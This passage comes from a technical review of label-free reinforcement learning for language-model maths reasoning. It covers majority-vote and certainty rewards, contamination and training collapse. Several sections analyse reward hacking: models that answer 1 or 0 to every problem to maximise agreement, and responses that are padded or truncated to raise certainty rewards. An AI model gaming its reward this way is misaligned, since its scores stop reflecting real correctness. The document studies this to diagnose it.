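and larger batches don't reduce it further. Here ε is the share of wrong labels, ℓₑ and ℓ_g are the typical lengths of an error and a gold gradient, and ρₑ and ρ_g are the average alignments between pairs of each. Wang, Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the size of the training set. In their bound on generalisation error, the part caused by systematically wrong pseudo-labels need not shrink as the number of training examples grows.

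In practice, the errors were almost unrelated across problems. On problems where the majority answer was wrong, the errors for two problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.0002, about what a random reward would produce. The gold gradients for the same problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.0066.

### Comparing the vote with the gold reward

Even two gold updates from different problems point in somewhat different directions, so a cosine of 1 is too strict a standard for comparing the vote with the gold reward. Wilson and colleagues divided the problems into two halves at random and measured three cosines: X between the vote's update on one half and the gold update on the other, Y between the two gold updates, and Z between the two vote updates. The ratio

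X / √(YZ)

removes the noise from the choice of problems. It estimates the cosine that the two kinds of update would have in an extremely large batch. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
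| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

All five estimates are close to 1, although the intervals for the Llama models are wide enough to hide a modest difference.

These figures leave out problems on which the gold reward gives no signal, where the vote can do the most unopposed harm. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the length of the vote's update rose from 1.14 to 1.62 times that of the gold update, and misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The corrected cosine barely changed, at 0.985. The formulas above imply that the part of the vote's update in the gold direction also grew, from about 1.06 to 1.44 times the length of the gold update. Problems with no correct response apparently still pushed the model partly in the right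 direction.

One reason may be that about a third of the untrained model's responses had no answer the program could extract. Both rewards give such responses 0 on every problem, so the model can learn to state a final answer even from problems with wrong labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Whether errors cancel should depend on whether they follow a pattern. To test this, Wilson and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and reversed some of the gold rewards. In one version, they reversed randomly chosen rewards. In the other, they reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, which favours short responses on every problem. The table shows the noise-corrected cosine between each version's update and the true gold update.

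| Rewards reversed | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors left the update's direction intact, while patterned errors at the same rates nearly destroyed it at 20% and reversed it at 30%. Random errors do make the update smaller. If the program reverses each reward with probability ε, the expected update is 1 − 2ε times the gold update, or 60% of it when ε is 20%. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a more general form for a closely related algorithm, in which the factor is Youden's index, or 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates.

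The same test shows a weakness of certainty rewards, which tend to favour the same style of response on every problem. With self-certainty, the reward used in Intuitor, the corrected cosine was 0.90 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base but only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Much of the difference came from response length. After Wilson and colleagues controlled for length, the cosine was at least 0.94 for the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 for the two Llama models. This fits earlier experiments, in which certainty rewards gave weaker results with Llama.

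### Repairs on problems outside the training set

If what a model learns on one problem carries over to others, training should correct some wrong majority answers on problems the model never trains on. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority rewards on 29,000 problems and tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the majority answer over 64 responses was wrong on 66 of the test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). Chance variation between two sets of samples would have changed about 7%. Of the 68 majority answers that were initially right, three became wrong.

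The model received no labels for the test problems, right or wrong, so an account that treats each problem separately can't explain these repairs. Leakage from the training set is also unlikely to be the cause. One of the 134 problems appeared word for word in the training data and two others were close matches, but leaving out all three hardly changed the repair rate. The vote already ignored responses without a readable answer, so the repairs don't come simply from an increase in readable answers, though that increase could have changed some votes.

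### Training on deliberately wrong labels

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also found that training on problems with correct labels improves accuracy on problems with wrong ones. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing half of the correct labels with wrong answers that the model had produced. Early in training, the accuracy of the majority answer rose about equally on both halves, and the problems with wrong labels fell behind only later.

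The model still improved when 70% of its labels were wrong. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% before training to 35.0%, almost the same as the 35.5% it reached with half of the labels wrong. With 90% wrong, the score fell to 21.7%.

The type of wrong label also matters. When Yang and colleagues used wrong labels that the model would almost never produce, it still scored 36.2% with 90% of the labels wrong. No response matches such a label, so every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem. TTRL doesn't have this protection, because each of its wrong labels is an answer the model has just given.

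Wrong labels can still harm a model that tolerates them. In the same experiment, the model scored 44.5% when 10% of the labels were wrong answers it would almost never give, but only 38.2% when those labels were wrong answers it had produced. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that models trained on clean labels clearly outperformed models trained on noisy ones on three benchmarks. Five newer algorithms were no more robust to the noise than GRPO. On AIME, the models trained on noisy labels showed signs of collapse after 400 steps, while the one trained on clean labels kept improving.

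### How far the batch-level account reaches

Wilson and colleagues measured gradients in five models but trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps with two runs per reward. Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the result may not hold for other model families. Two updates can also agree at every step and still produce different models, and training with gold rewards still ended with higher held-out majority accuracy.

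Small errors can build up over time. Across nine training steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the gold gradients, so they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Wilson and colleagues expect the errors to do more harm when the same misconception affects many problems, or when training repeats the same problems until their errors add up.

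In TTRL's best-known experiment, the model made 80 passes over the 30 problems in AIME. That is fewer than the 37 or so problems at which the common part of the gold gradients becomes larger than the rest. The errors therefore had much less chance to cancel than in a large batch of fresh problems. The better explanation for the gain on AIME is probably that training sharpened answers that were already in the lead, especially as the final score was so close to the accuracy of the first vote.

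Neither account fully explains the run on 32 problems with almost entirely wrong labels. The model saw the same problems hundreds of times, so the label errors should have accumulated, yet it improved on other contests. He et al. suggest that training on such a small set changes the model only locally. That could explain why the model didn't collapse, but not why it improved on problems it had never seen.

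## How much of the gain is new ability?

A benchmark score can rise for four reasons. The model may present its answers in a form the grading program can read. It may more reliably solve problems it already solved some of the time. It may recall test questions and solutions from its pre-training data, or it may solve problems it couldn't solve before. All four raise pass@1, so distinguishing them requires other measurements.

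| Reason for the gain | Check | Result if this is the whole reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Count correct answers in any format, and use the best prompt and a generous length limit | The gain disappears |
| Reliability | Compare pass@1 with maj@k and pass@k for large k | Only pass@1 and votes over a few responses rise much |
| Recall | Test on questions written after the model's training data | The gain disappears |
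| New ability | Measure pass@k for large k on new questions | pass@k rises |

### Formatting and unfinished answers

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen models on the 7,500 MATH training problems with three certainty rewards: self-certainty, average log-probability and token entropy. The grading program looked for a boxed final answer, and responses could have at most 3,072 tokens. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, the researchers also counted correct answers that the program could not credit.

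| Training steps | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The official score rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps, while the number of correct answers fell by two. The whole gain therefore came from formatting. (The paper's text gives the last total as 235, which is actually the number of wrong answers.)

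Qwen3-1.7B's responses to one algebra problem show how this happens. The untrained model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, but kept checking the answer's form until it hit the token limit. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it worked out the remainder directly and put it in a box. After 80 steps, it added the coefficients incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. When the reward was self-certainty, the frequency of words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" in this model's responses fell by more than a third over 80 steps.

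Stopping early helps most when the length limit is tight. Training Qwen3-4B on token entropy for 80 steps raised its MATH-500 score from 59.1% to 78.8%. On AIME 2025, where the length limit was 20,480 tokens, the same training lowered its score from 50.0% to 30.8%. AIME is also harder and much smaller, so the length limit may not be the only cause of the difference.

Most of the gains came within about 20 steps. With self-certainty, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 64.9% to 77.8% on GSM8K by step 20 but had fallen to 67.0% by step 80. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was an exception, with its MATH-500 score still rising at step 80.

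Training with gold rewards, which are based on the true answers, also improves formatting. When Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67% to 84% in the first eight steps. A label-free method can therefore match gold rewards early in training by teaching the model to format its answers properly.

Instruction-tuned models have less of this to learn. None of the three certainty rewards helped Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, whose MATH-500 score fell from 63.6% to between 57.9% and 62.1% after 20 steps. To find out where the benefit disappears, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version,

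θ = r·θ_instruct + (1 − r)·θ_base,

and trained each blend with self-certainty. Blends with r up to 0.15 improved clearly, while the blend with r = 0.2 and the full instruction-tuned model improved little or not at all. The researchers attribute this to entropy, which was 0.81 for the base model, 0.49 at r = 0.15 and 0.44 at r = 0.2. But adding instruction-tuned weights also makes a model better at following the required format, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. High entropy doesn't guarantee success either. He and colleagues found that base models from the Qwen and Llama families started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned relatives but did worse when trained on majority votes.

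### Random and incorrect rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards that were unrelated to correctness or favoured wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math models still improved greatly on MATH-500, but several other model families did not. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved noticeably both when rewards were random and when they went only to responses that matched an incorrect majority answer. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained little or got worse, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only slightly.

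A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so when training on one raises a model's score, whatever raised it was already in the model. A Qwen model's gain on MATH-500 is therefore weak evidence that a label-free reward has taught it anything, unless the gain is clearly larger than the gain from a random reward.

Formatting is again part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen base models scored much lower with the official chat template, the fixed layout that marks the user's and the model's turns, than without it. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it already achieved without the template.

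### Leaked test questions

Wu and colleagues argue that the rest is mainly recall. To test this, they gave models the first 60% of each benchmark problem and checked whether the models reproduced the remaining text word for word. The table shows the percentage of problems for which they did.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
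| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems when it was given only the first 60% of each problem's text. On the same test with LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it scored 2%.

These results matter for TTRL because three of its four original benchmarks are in the top half of the table. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of six of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and TTRL's best-known gain is about eight problems on the same test. If the two sets of problems overlap, some of that gain may be recall, but a model can know the text of a problem without being able to solve it.

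To rule out leaks, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps, using 700 problems of each length for training and 300 for testing. Few answers were exactly right, because many were long decimals, so the reward depended on how close the model's answer a came to the true value b:

r = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily until its average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect majority answers gave unstable gains at best, which faded as the problems grew longer. Rewarding the opposite of correctness quickly ruined the model.

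The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve mathematical performance in general. It provides less evidence about TTRL, because its majority-vote condition used only incorrect labels, whereas TTRL trains on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Voting also works poorly for long arithmetic, since two responses with slightly different decimals count as disagreeing.

### The dispute over contamination

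A random reward should push the model equally in all directions, so it can favour memorised answers only if something else in training is asymmetric. Shao and colleagues found a possible source of asymmetry in GRPO's clipping, which stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by about 20%. A token at 50% reaches this limit at 60%, but a token at 85% would have to pass 102%, so the limit never applies to it. Over many random updates, tokens that are already very likely could therefore gain an advantage.

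Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) dispute this account. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. They also dispute that contamination explains the gains. The accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain similarly, although it may also have seen the test questions.

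The result for the smaller Qwen model suggests that leaked questions alone aren't enough. The Llama result is less convincing, because Chen, Li and colleagues note that both the original Llama and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The Llama model's low starting score also suggests that some of its responses were unfinished. Zuo and colleagues measured 89.6% for what appears to be the same model with a much higher length limit than the 8,192 tokens used here, so random rewards may have helped the model finish more often.

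Chen, Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why strong models should benefit more. If c of G responses are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct responses (before division by the standard deviation) by an average of

c(G − c) / G.

With 12 correct responses out of 16, the loss is 3, which is also the total advantage that true labels would have given the correct responses. A random reward therefore leaves them with no advantage on average. The formula may help explain why training fluctuates less when nearly all responses are correct, but it doesn't explain why the model improves.

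It is unclear whether random rewards reliably improve reasoning. Chen, Li and colleagues cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that the improvement is inconsistent and that random rewards can make reasoning worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the network for the cause of the reported gains and identifies layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats questions that the model gets right only after training as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion.

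### Newer questions and other models

TTRL sometimes improves scores on questions that the model is very unlikely to have memorised. In the replications, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 9 to 11 points on AIME 2025, a contest held after the model's release. Because the model was already instruction-tuned, the gain is also less likely to come from better basic formatting. However, it amounts to only about three problems, and newer models in thinking mode gained much less on recent contests.

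The evidence for entropy minimisation is more mixed. One-question training also helped a model whose pre-training data excluded the benchmark questions, so the gain doesn't depend on leaked questions, though it could still come from better formatting. On MATH-500, the entropy methods of Agarwal and colleagues raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by less than two points. TTRL raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 15 points on the same test, and the memorisation check showed little sign that this model's base version had seen the questions.

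*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared model families on separate training pools in mathematics, science and graph puzzles. Training on majority votes gave lasting gains only to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while and then collapsed. Training on self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

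The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning before reinforcement learning, and it could then learn from majority votes. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not have this effect. The gains were larger when they first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The instruction-tuned Llama, which had neither kind of preparation, stayed level or got worse. The difference between Qwen and Llama therefore seems to come from their earlier training rather than from anything permanent about either family. This fits the view that label-free training draws on abilities a model already has.

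### Majority accuracy after training

If training only makes a model more consistent, the accuracy of a majority vote over many responses should hardly improve, because voting already removes most of the inconsistency. Wilson and colleagues tested this on MATH-500 after 20 steps of training on other problems. Training on majority votes raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from gold rewards. It raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses by 2.6 points, about a quarter of the 9.9-point gain from gold rewards.

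Most of the benefit of vote training was therefore greater reliability, but not all of it. Majority accuracy also rose by a statistically significant 2.6 points, and the gain was larger on the 134 hardest problems.

| Responses in the vote | Before training | After vote training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.5% | 37.4% |
| 4 | 29.2% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 44.3% | 54.3% |
| 64 | 50.3% | 58.5% |

Training can correct the majority answer on a problem the model could already solve. For example, the model may have given the right answer in 10 of 64 responses before training and in 30 afterwards. Pass@k is a better test of new ability because it counts a problem as solved if any of k responses is correct. After ten steps, pass@64 on the hardest problems averaged 86.2% with vote training and 85.5% with gold rewards, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Majority accuracy was 54.1% with vote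 training and 59.0% with gold rewards. Compared with vote training, gold rewards made correct responses more common but did not enable the model to solve more problems within 64 attempts.

pass@k has limits too. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and on multiple-choice questions random guessing brings pass@k close to 100% when k is large.

### A fair baseline

TTRL generates thousands of responses per problem, so a fair baseline is a majority vote over a similar number of responses from the untrained model. He et al. came close to this by sampling 1,024 responses per problem. The table compares the accuracy of that vote with the average accuracy of a single response after TTRL.

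| Model | Vote of 32, untrained | Vote of 1,024, untrained | One response after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 38.4% | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.2% | 50.8% | 68.1% |

The vote barely changes after 32 responses, so sampling even more would probably not close the gap. He et al. label the test AIME 2024, but the figures probably come from AMC, because the final scores are identical to those Zuo et al. report for AMC and far above their AIME scores.

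He et al. conclude that TTRL enables a model to solve a broader range of problems. The table shows more than greater consistency on each problem, because the trained model beats the untrained model's majority vote. But it doesn't show that the untrained model couldn't solve the extra problems, which would require pass@k. If the test was AMC, leaked questions could also explain some of the gain, because a model that seldom retrieves a memorised solution under a particular template could do so much more often after training. The untrained model should also vote with its best prompt and enough tokens to finish its answers, or the comparison will count repaired formatting as an advantage of training.

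Scoring a model on the questions it trained on is legitimate for some claims but not others. For someone with a fixed set of questions and no answers, the score after TTRL measures exactly how well the model would do on those questions. But it is a poor basis for comparing training methods. From published results, Wilson and colleagues found that TTRL on the test questions achieved about 110% of the improvement from training on different questions with true answers. In two other groups' experiments, where vote training also used questions separate from the test, it achieved a little over 80% on average.

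### The value of a reliable single answer

Defenders of label-free training can reply that making a model more reliable is useful even if it gains no new ability. A user usually wants one answer, and sampling dozens for every question takes a lot of time and compute.

Wilson and colleagues found that, on the hardest MATH-500 problems, one response from the trained model was more accurate than a vote over four responses from the untrained model but less accurate than a vote over 16. Training therefore saved roughly three to 15 responses per question. The 20 training steps used 81,920 responses, so on problems like these it would take roughly 5,500 to 27,000 later questions to save as many responses as training used, not counting the compute for updating the weights.

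This argument is much weaker if the operator trains on a single exam and then discards the weights. The compute spent on training then doesn't help with any later questions, so TTRL is worth using only if it gets more answers right than an ordinary vote would have.

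## When and how does training collapse?

When a model trains on a reward it makes itself, its accuracy often rises for a while and then falls, sometimes to almost zero. The reward keeps rising even as accuracy falls, because a model can maximise agreement among its answers without being right. This makes it risky to train on more questions or for longer, which would otherwise spread the training compute over more answers.

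With a large enough vote, the average majority reward is

average over prompts x of m(x),

where m(x) is the share of responses to x that give the most frequent answer. The share of correct responses doesn't appear in the formula. A model that reaches its favourite answer 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average. A model that answers 1 to every problem earns the full reward of 1, although hardly any of its answers are right.

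Any fixed rule that assigns one answer to each prompt also earns full reward, whether the answers are all correct, all wrong or all the same, but the gold reward is highest only when they are all correct. A constant answer is the simplest such rule because the model can ignore the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that majority voting would reward a model for answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Another group had already trained a model that did nearly this.

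### Self-rewarded training

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., May 2025) described self-rewarded training (SRT) a month after TTRL was released. SRT uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but most of the paper's experiments used separate pools of training questions and ran for much longer.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 16 problems per step, sampling 32 responses to each and using all 32 for both the vote and the update. They tried three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from before 2024, and DAPO, a harder collection of about 17,400 competition problems. The test score was the average accuracy of a single response on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

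At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the original model's accuracy with each pool. On MATH and the old AIME problems, it matched the best results of training with gold rewards. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with gold rewards. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with gold rewards eventually reached, and then fell. Training on MATH also collapsed, but only after about 1,500 steps, which is more than two passes through the pool. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, stayed stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO.

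When accuracy fell on DAPO, the average self-made reward jumped and the KL divergence from the original model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model gave 1 as its final answer to every prompt, surrounded by unrelated fragments of text. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5, it wrote the word "espionage" and a boxed 1. (The answer is 8.)

The reasoning can turn into gibberish because a majority-vote reward compares only final answers. Once the model no longer needs its reasoning to reach agreement, the reward does nothing to keep it coherent. Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the answer as essentially random, with very high entropy. Falling entropy is therefore not a reliable warning of this kind of collapse, because the final answers can become identical while the rest of the text becomes more varied.

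### Correct reasoning with the wrong answer

A model can also collapse to a constant answer while still writing sensible solutions. Qwen2.5-3B did this after about 500 steps when Rahman and colleagues trained it on science questions with majority-vote rewards.

They print two responses from step 846. The first is to a question about how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated that this takes 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. The second is to a question about the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against a resistance proportional to its speed, with constant k. The model derived the correct result, τ₀/k, but again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward because all the other responses to the same question also gave 0 as the final answer.

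In these two cases the model could still solve the problem but no longer reported the solution. Grading only the final answers would make this look like a complete loss of ability. Two examples can't show how often this happens. The model trained on DAPO produced no usable reasoning at all, so the term "collapse" evidently covers different kinds of damage.

Problem difficulty wasn't the only cause, either, since Rahman and colleagues had removed every problem that the original model failed in all 16 attempts or solved in all 16.

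### Five rewards and how they fail

Certainty rewards give a model other ways to score highly without being right, and these ways depend on the reward's formula. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five intrinsic rewards, tuning the settings separately for each.

| Reward | A way to raise it without better answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probability of the response | Write less | Responses became very short |
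| Average negative token entropy | Add predictable text | Responses became repetitive |
| Average log-probability | Add predictable text | Responses became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Write text that rules out most of the vocabulary | Accuracy declined slowly |
| Majority vote | Agree on any final answer | Accuracy declined slowly |

Using raw probability as the reward strongly favours short responses. If a model writes a careful solution of 200 tokens and gives each token a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of about 0.0035%. A bare answer of five tokens has a probability of about 3.1%, even if the model gives each token a probability of only 50%. The bare answer therefore receives nearly 900 times the reward.

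Averaging over the length of the response removes the advantage of short responses but gives long ones an advantage instead. A 200-token solution with 0.5 bits of entropy per token has a total of 100 bits. If the model then repeats a phrase for another 600 tokens, at 0.02 bits each because the repetition is easy to predict, the total rises to 112 bits but the average falls to 0.14. The reward improves even though the added text contains nothing new. He and colleagues suggest that using the average log-probability would probably reduce the bias towards short responses, but in their own experiment that reward led to repetition.

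Neither trick raises a reward based on majority vote. To increase that reward, the model has to make its answers agree more often. That is harder than adding filler, which may be why the decline is slower.

Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so the formula doesn't rule out padding. He and colleagues attribute the slower decline to a weaker link between a response's probability and its reward. Making a response more likely directly raises its log-probability reward, which strengthens the next update, whereas even an improbable response can score highly on self-certainty.

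Self-certainty may appear stable partly because the model learns little from it. In some of the tuning runs, it neither damaged the model nor improved it much. But in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues, self-certainty always led to collapse. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B failed after about 200 steps on mathematics with self-certainty but remained stable with majority voting.

A slow decline can still end in collapse. The comparison covered one pass through DAPO, or roughly 270 steps. When He and colleagues combined the settings that had seemed most stable and trained for longer, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes.

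### What makes collapse come sooner

In these experiments, sampling more responses per problem made the majority vote more reliable but training less stable. With 32 responses per problem, training collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for the whole pass. He et al. argue that more responses strengthen the signal in favour of the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

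Training also collapsed much sooner, within 20 steps, when they split each batch of 64 problems into single-problem updates. They attribute this to the program computing all the rewards at the start of a step, so that later updates use rewards that no longer match the current model. But 20 such steps contain up to 1,280 updates, compared with roughly 1,000 in the longest-lasting run, so the large number of updates may explain much of the difference.

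The choice of model also affected whether and when training collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a 1.5B Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable for much longer than the larger Qwen3-4B-Base, and He and colleagues suspect that larger models fit noisy rewards more readily.

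### Why small test sets are often spared

The original TTRL paper reported large gains on AIME and other small test sets, with no sign of a similar collapse. To test whether the amount of data explains the difference, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the runs differed in the number of distinct problems but not the number of updates.

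| Problems in the subset | Passes through the subset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

The results for the three smallest subsets held over three random seeds. With 32 problems, the responses soon agreed almost completely, but accuracy stayed high. The model trained on these problems hundreds of times without collapsing, so repetition alone can't be the cause. Collapse also doesn't depend in any simple way on how many labels are wrong. In the earlier experiment on 32 problems, almost all the majority answers were wrong, but the model still improved on other contests. The earlier run on 40 AMC test questions was also stable.

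He et al. propose that training on a small set causes only local changes, making the model more certain about a few particular problems while its general way of answering stays much the same. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 training problems and about twice that with 512.

The divergence of 0.057 is probably an average per token, because agreement on the 32 problems became almost complete. If an answer goes from half of the responses to all of them, the divergence for whole responses must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69, however the text changes. Over hundreds of tokens, 0.057 per token could still add up to a substantial change.

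A twofold difference in divergence is modest evidence for a distinction between local and general change. A model that starts giving a constant answer will move away from the original, so the higher divergence could be an effect of collapse as well as a cause. Each measurement also used the model's own training problems. Measuring divergence on other problems would test more directly whether the changes were local.

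Shafayat and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the training signal runs out on a small set of problems. The model quickly settles on one answer per problem, and problems with unanimous votes no longer change the weights. On a large pool, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its votes are divided, so training continues to push it towards agreement. This fits their run on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, where both accuracy and the self-generated reward soon levelled off.

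The two explanations are compatible, since a signal that runs out early leaves less time for general changes. Neither predicts the limit, which was between 128 and 512 problems for one small model on one source of problems. It could easily differ for other models or sources.

Training can also collapse on a small test set, as shown by the collapse on multiple-choice AMC problems and the three collapses reported by Wang, Wang and colleagues. MATH-500 is almost as large as the smallest DAPO subset that failed, but Zuo and colleagues made only ten passes through it, compared with 37.5 in the failed run. Some successful test-time runs may have avoided collapse only because they stopped early.

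### Smaller gains over a majority vote

Training can also remain stable on a test set without improving much over ordinary voting. Shafayat and colleagues compared maj@32 before and after training on the test questions and described the gains as limited but noticeable. The gains were larger on larger test sets.

Unlike a rise in pass@1, a rise in maj@32 means that training corrected some of the winning answers. Larger test sets may help because what the model learns on one problem can correct its answers to others, as in the experiments by Wilson and colleagues. If so, the same influence between problems can also cause collapse.

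For nearly every test problem, the trained model gave the same answer each time it responded. Shafayat and colleagues compare this with the degenerate behaviour on DAPO, but it can't be the same behaviour. Accuracy remained high, so the model must have settled on a separate answer for each problem rather than one answer for all of them.

### From one answer per problem to one answer for all

The convergence theorem described earlier predicts only the milder outcome, where each problem settles on its own initial majority answer. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) also analyses a single problem and describes training as collapsing onto the initial majority answer.

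If training only made the model converge on its initial vote for each prompt, final accuracy would equal the accuracy of those votes. It could fall below the starting accuracy only if the initial votes were less accurate than a single response. The prompt-by-prompt theory therefore can't explain why a model that does well at first ends up answering 1 to every prompt.

The timing on DAPO supports the same conclusion. Accuracy peaked at 400 to 600 steps, which at 16 problems per step is 6,400 to 9,600 problems, at most a little over half of the pool. It began to fall during the first pass, before any problem was repeated, so training on some problems must have changed the answers to others.

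In the science experiment, with 1,024 training problems and 64 per step, the model would have gone through the full set about 53 times by step 846. The theorem assumes that each problem's majority answer never changes, but here the answers to different problems had all become 0.

Training on one problem affects the model's answers to others because the same weights are used for all of them. Wilson and colleagues found that the errors from wrong labels largely cancelled out across problems. But the errors add up when many problems have the same wrong label. If that label is 1, for example, training on each of these problems makes the model more likely to answer 1 on the rest.

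*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) measured this effect in reinforcement learning with a flawed reward. It varied how widely the same hack worked across prompts, and compared the directions in which different prompts pushed the model towards the hack. The average cosine between these directions rose from 0.02 to 0.29 as the hack became more universal, compared with only 0.03 for correct answers. A universal hack therefore gets far more support from other prompts than correct answers do, because correct answers differ from problem to problem.

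The same work also measured how much training on other prompts increased the probability of the hack. With shared weights, this contribution rose from 6.6 to 12.2 as the hack became more universal. With separate weights for each prompt, it was exactly zero. Giving the same answer to every prompt is a universal hack of this kind, though the experiment was not specifically about majority voting.

A model could start giving the same answer to different hard problems, where the votes are widely scattered. Suppose four of 32 responses end in 1, and no other answer appears more than three times. The answer 1 wins the vote, and GRPO gives those four responses an advantage of +2.65 each and the other 28 an advantage of −0.38. The update makes the model slightly more likely to answer 1 on the next hard problem, where 1 may win again. On easier problems, a well-supported correct answer would at first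 keep its lead, but could lose it as the model answered 1 more often.

This sequence would fit the fact that training collapses earlier on DAPO than on the easier MATH problems. It would also help explain why training on a small set is less likely to collapse. With only 32 problems, the votes on each one can become unanimous before a shared habit develops, whereas a large pool keeps supplying problems with divided votes, on which the habit can spread.

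*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) includes this influence between problems in its theory. It analyses one problem alone, then connects many problems through a shared parameter, and identifies this connection as the cause of collapse. Earlier analyses of sharpening and falling entropy left out the connection and considered either a single prompt or an average over prompts.

### The Model Collapse Step

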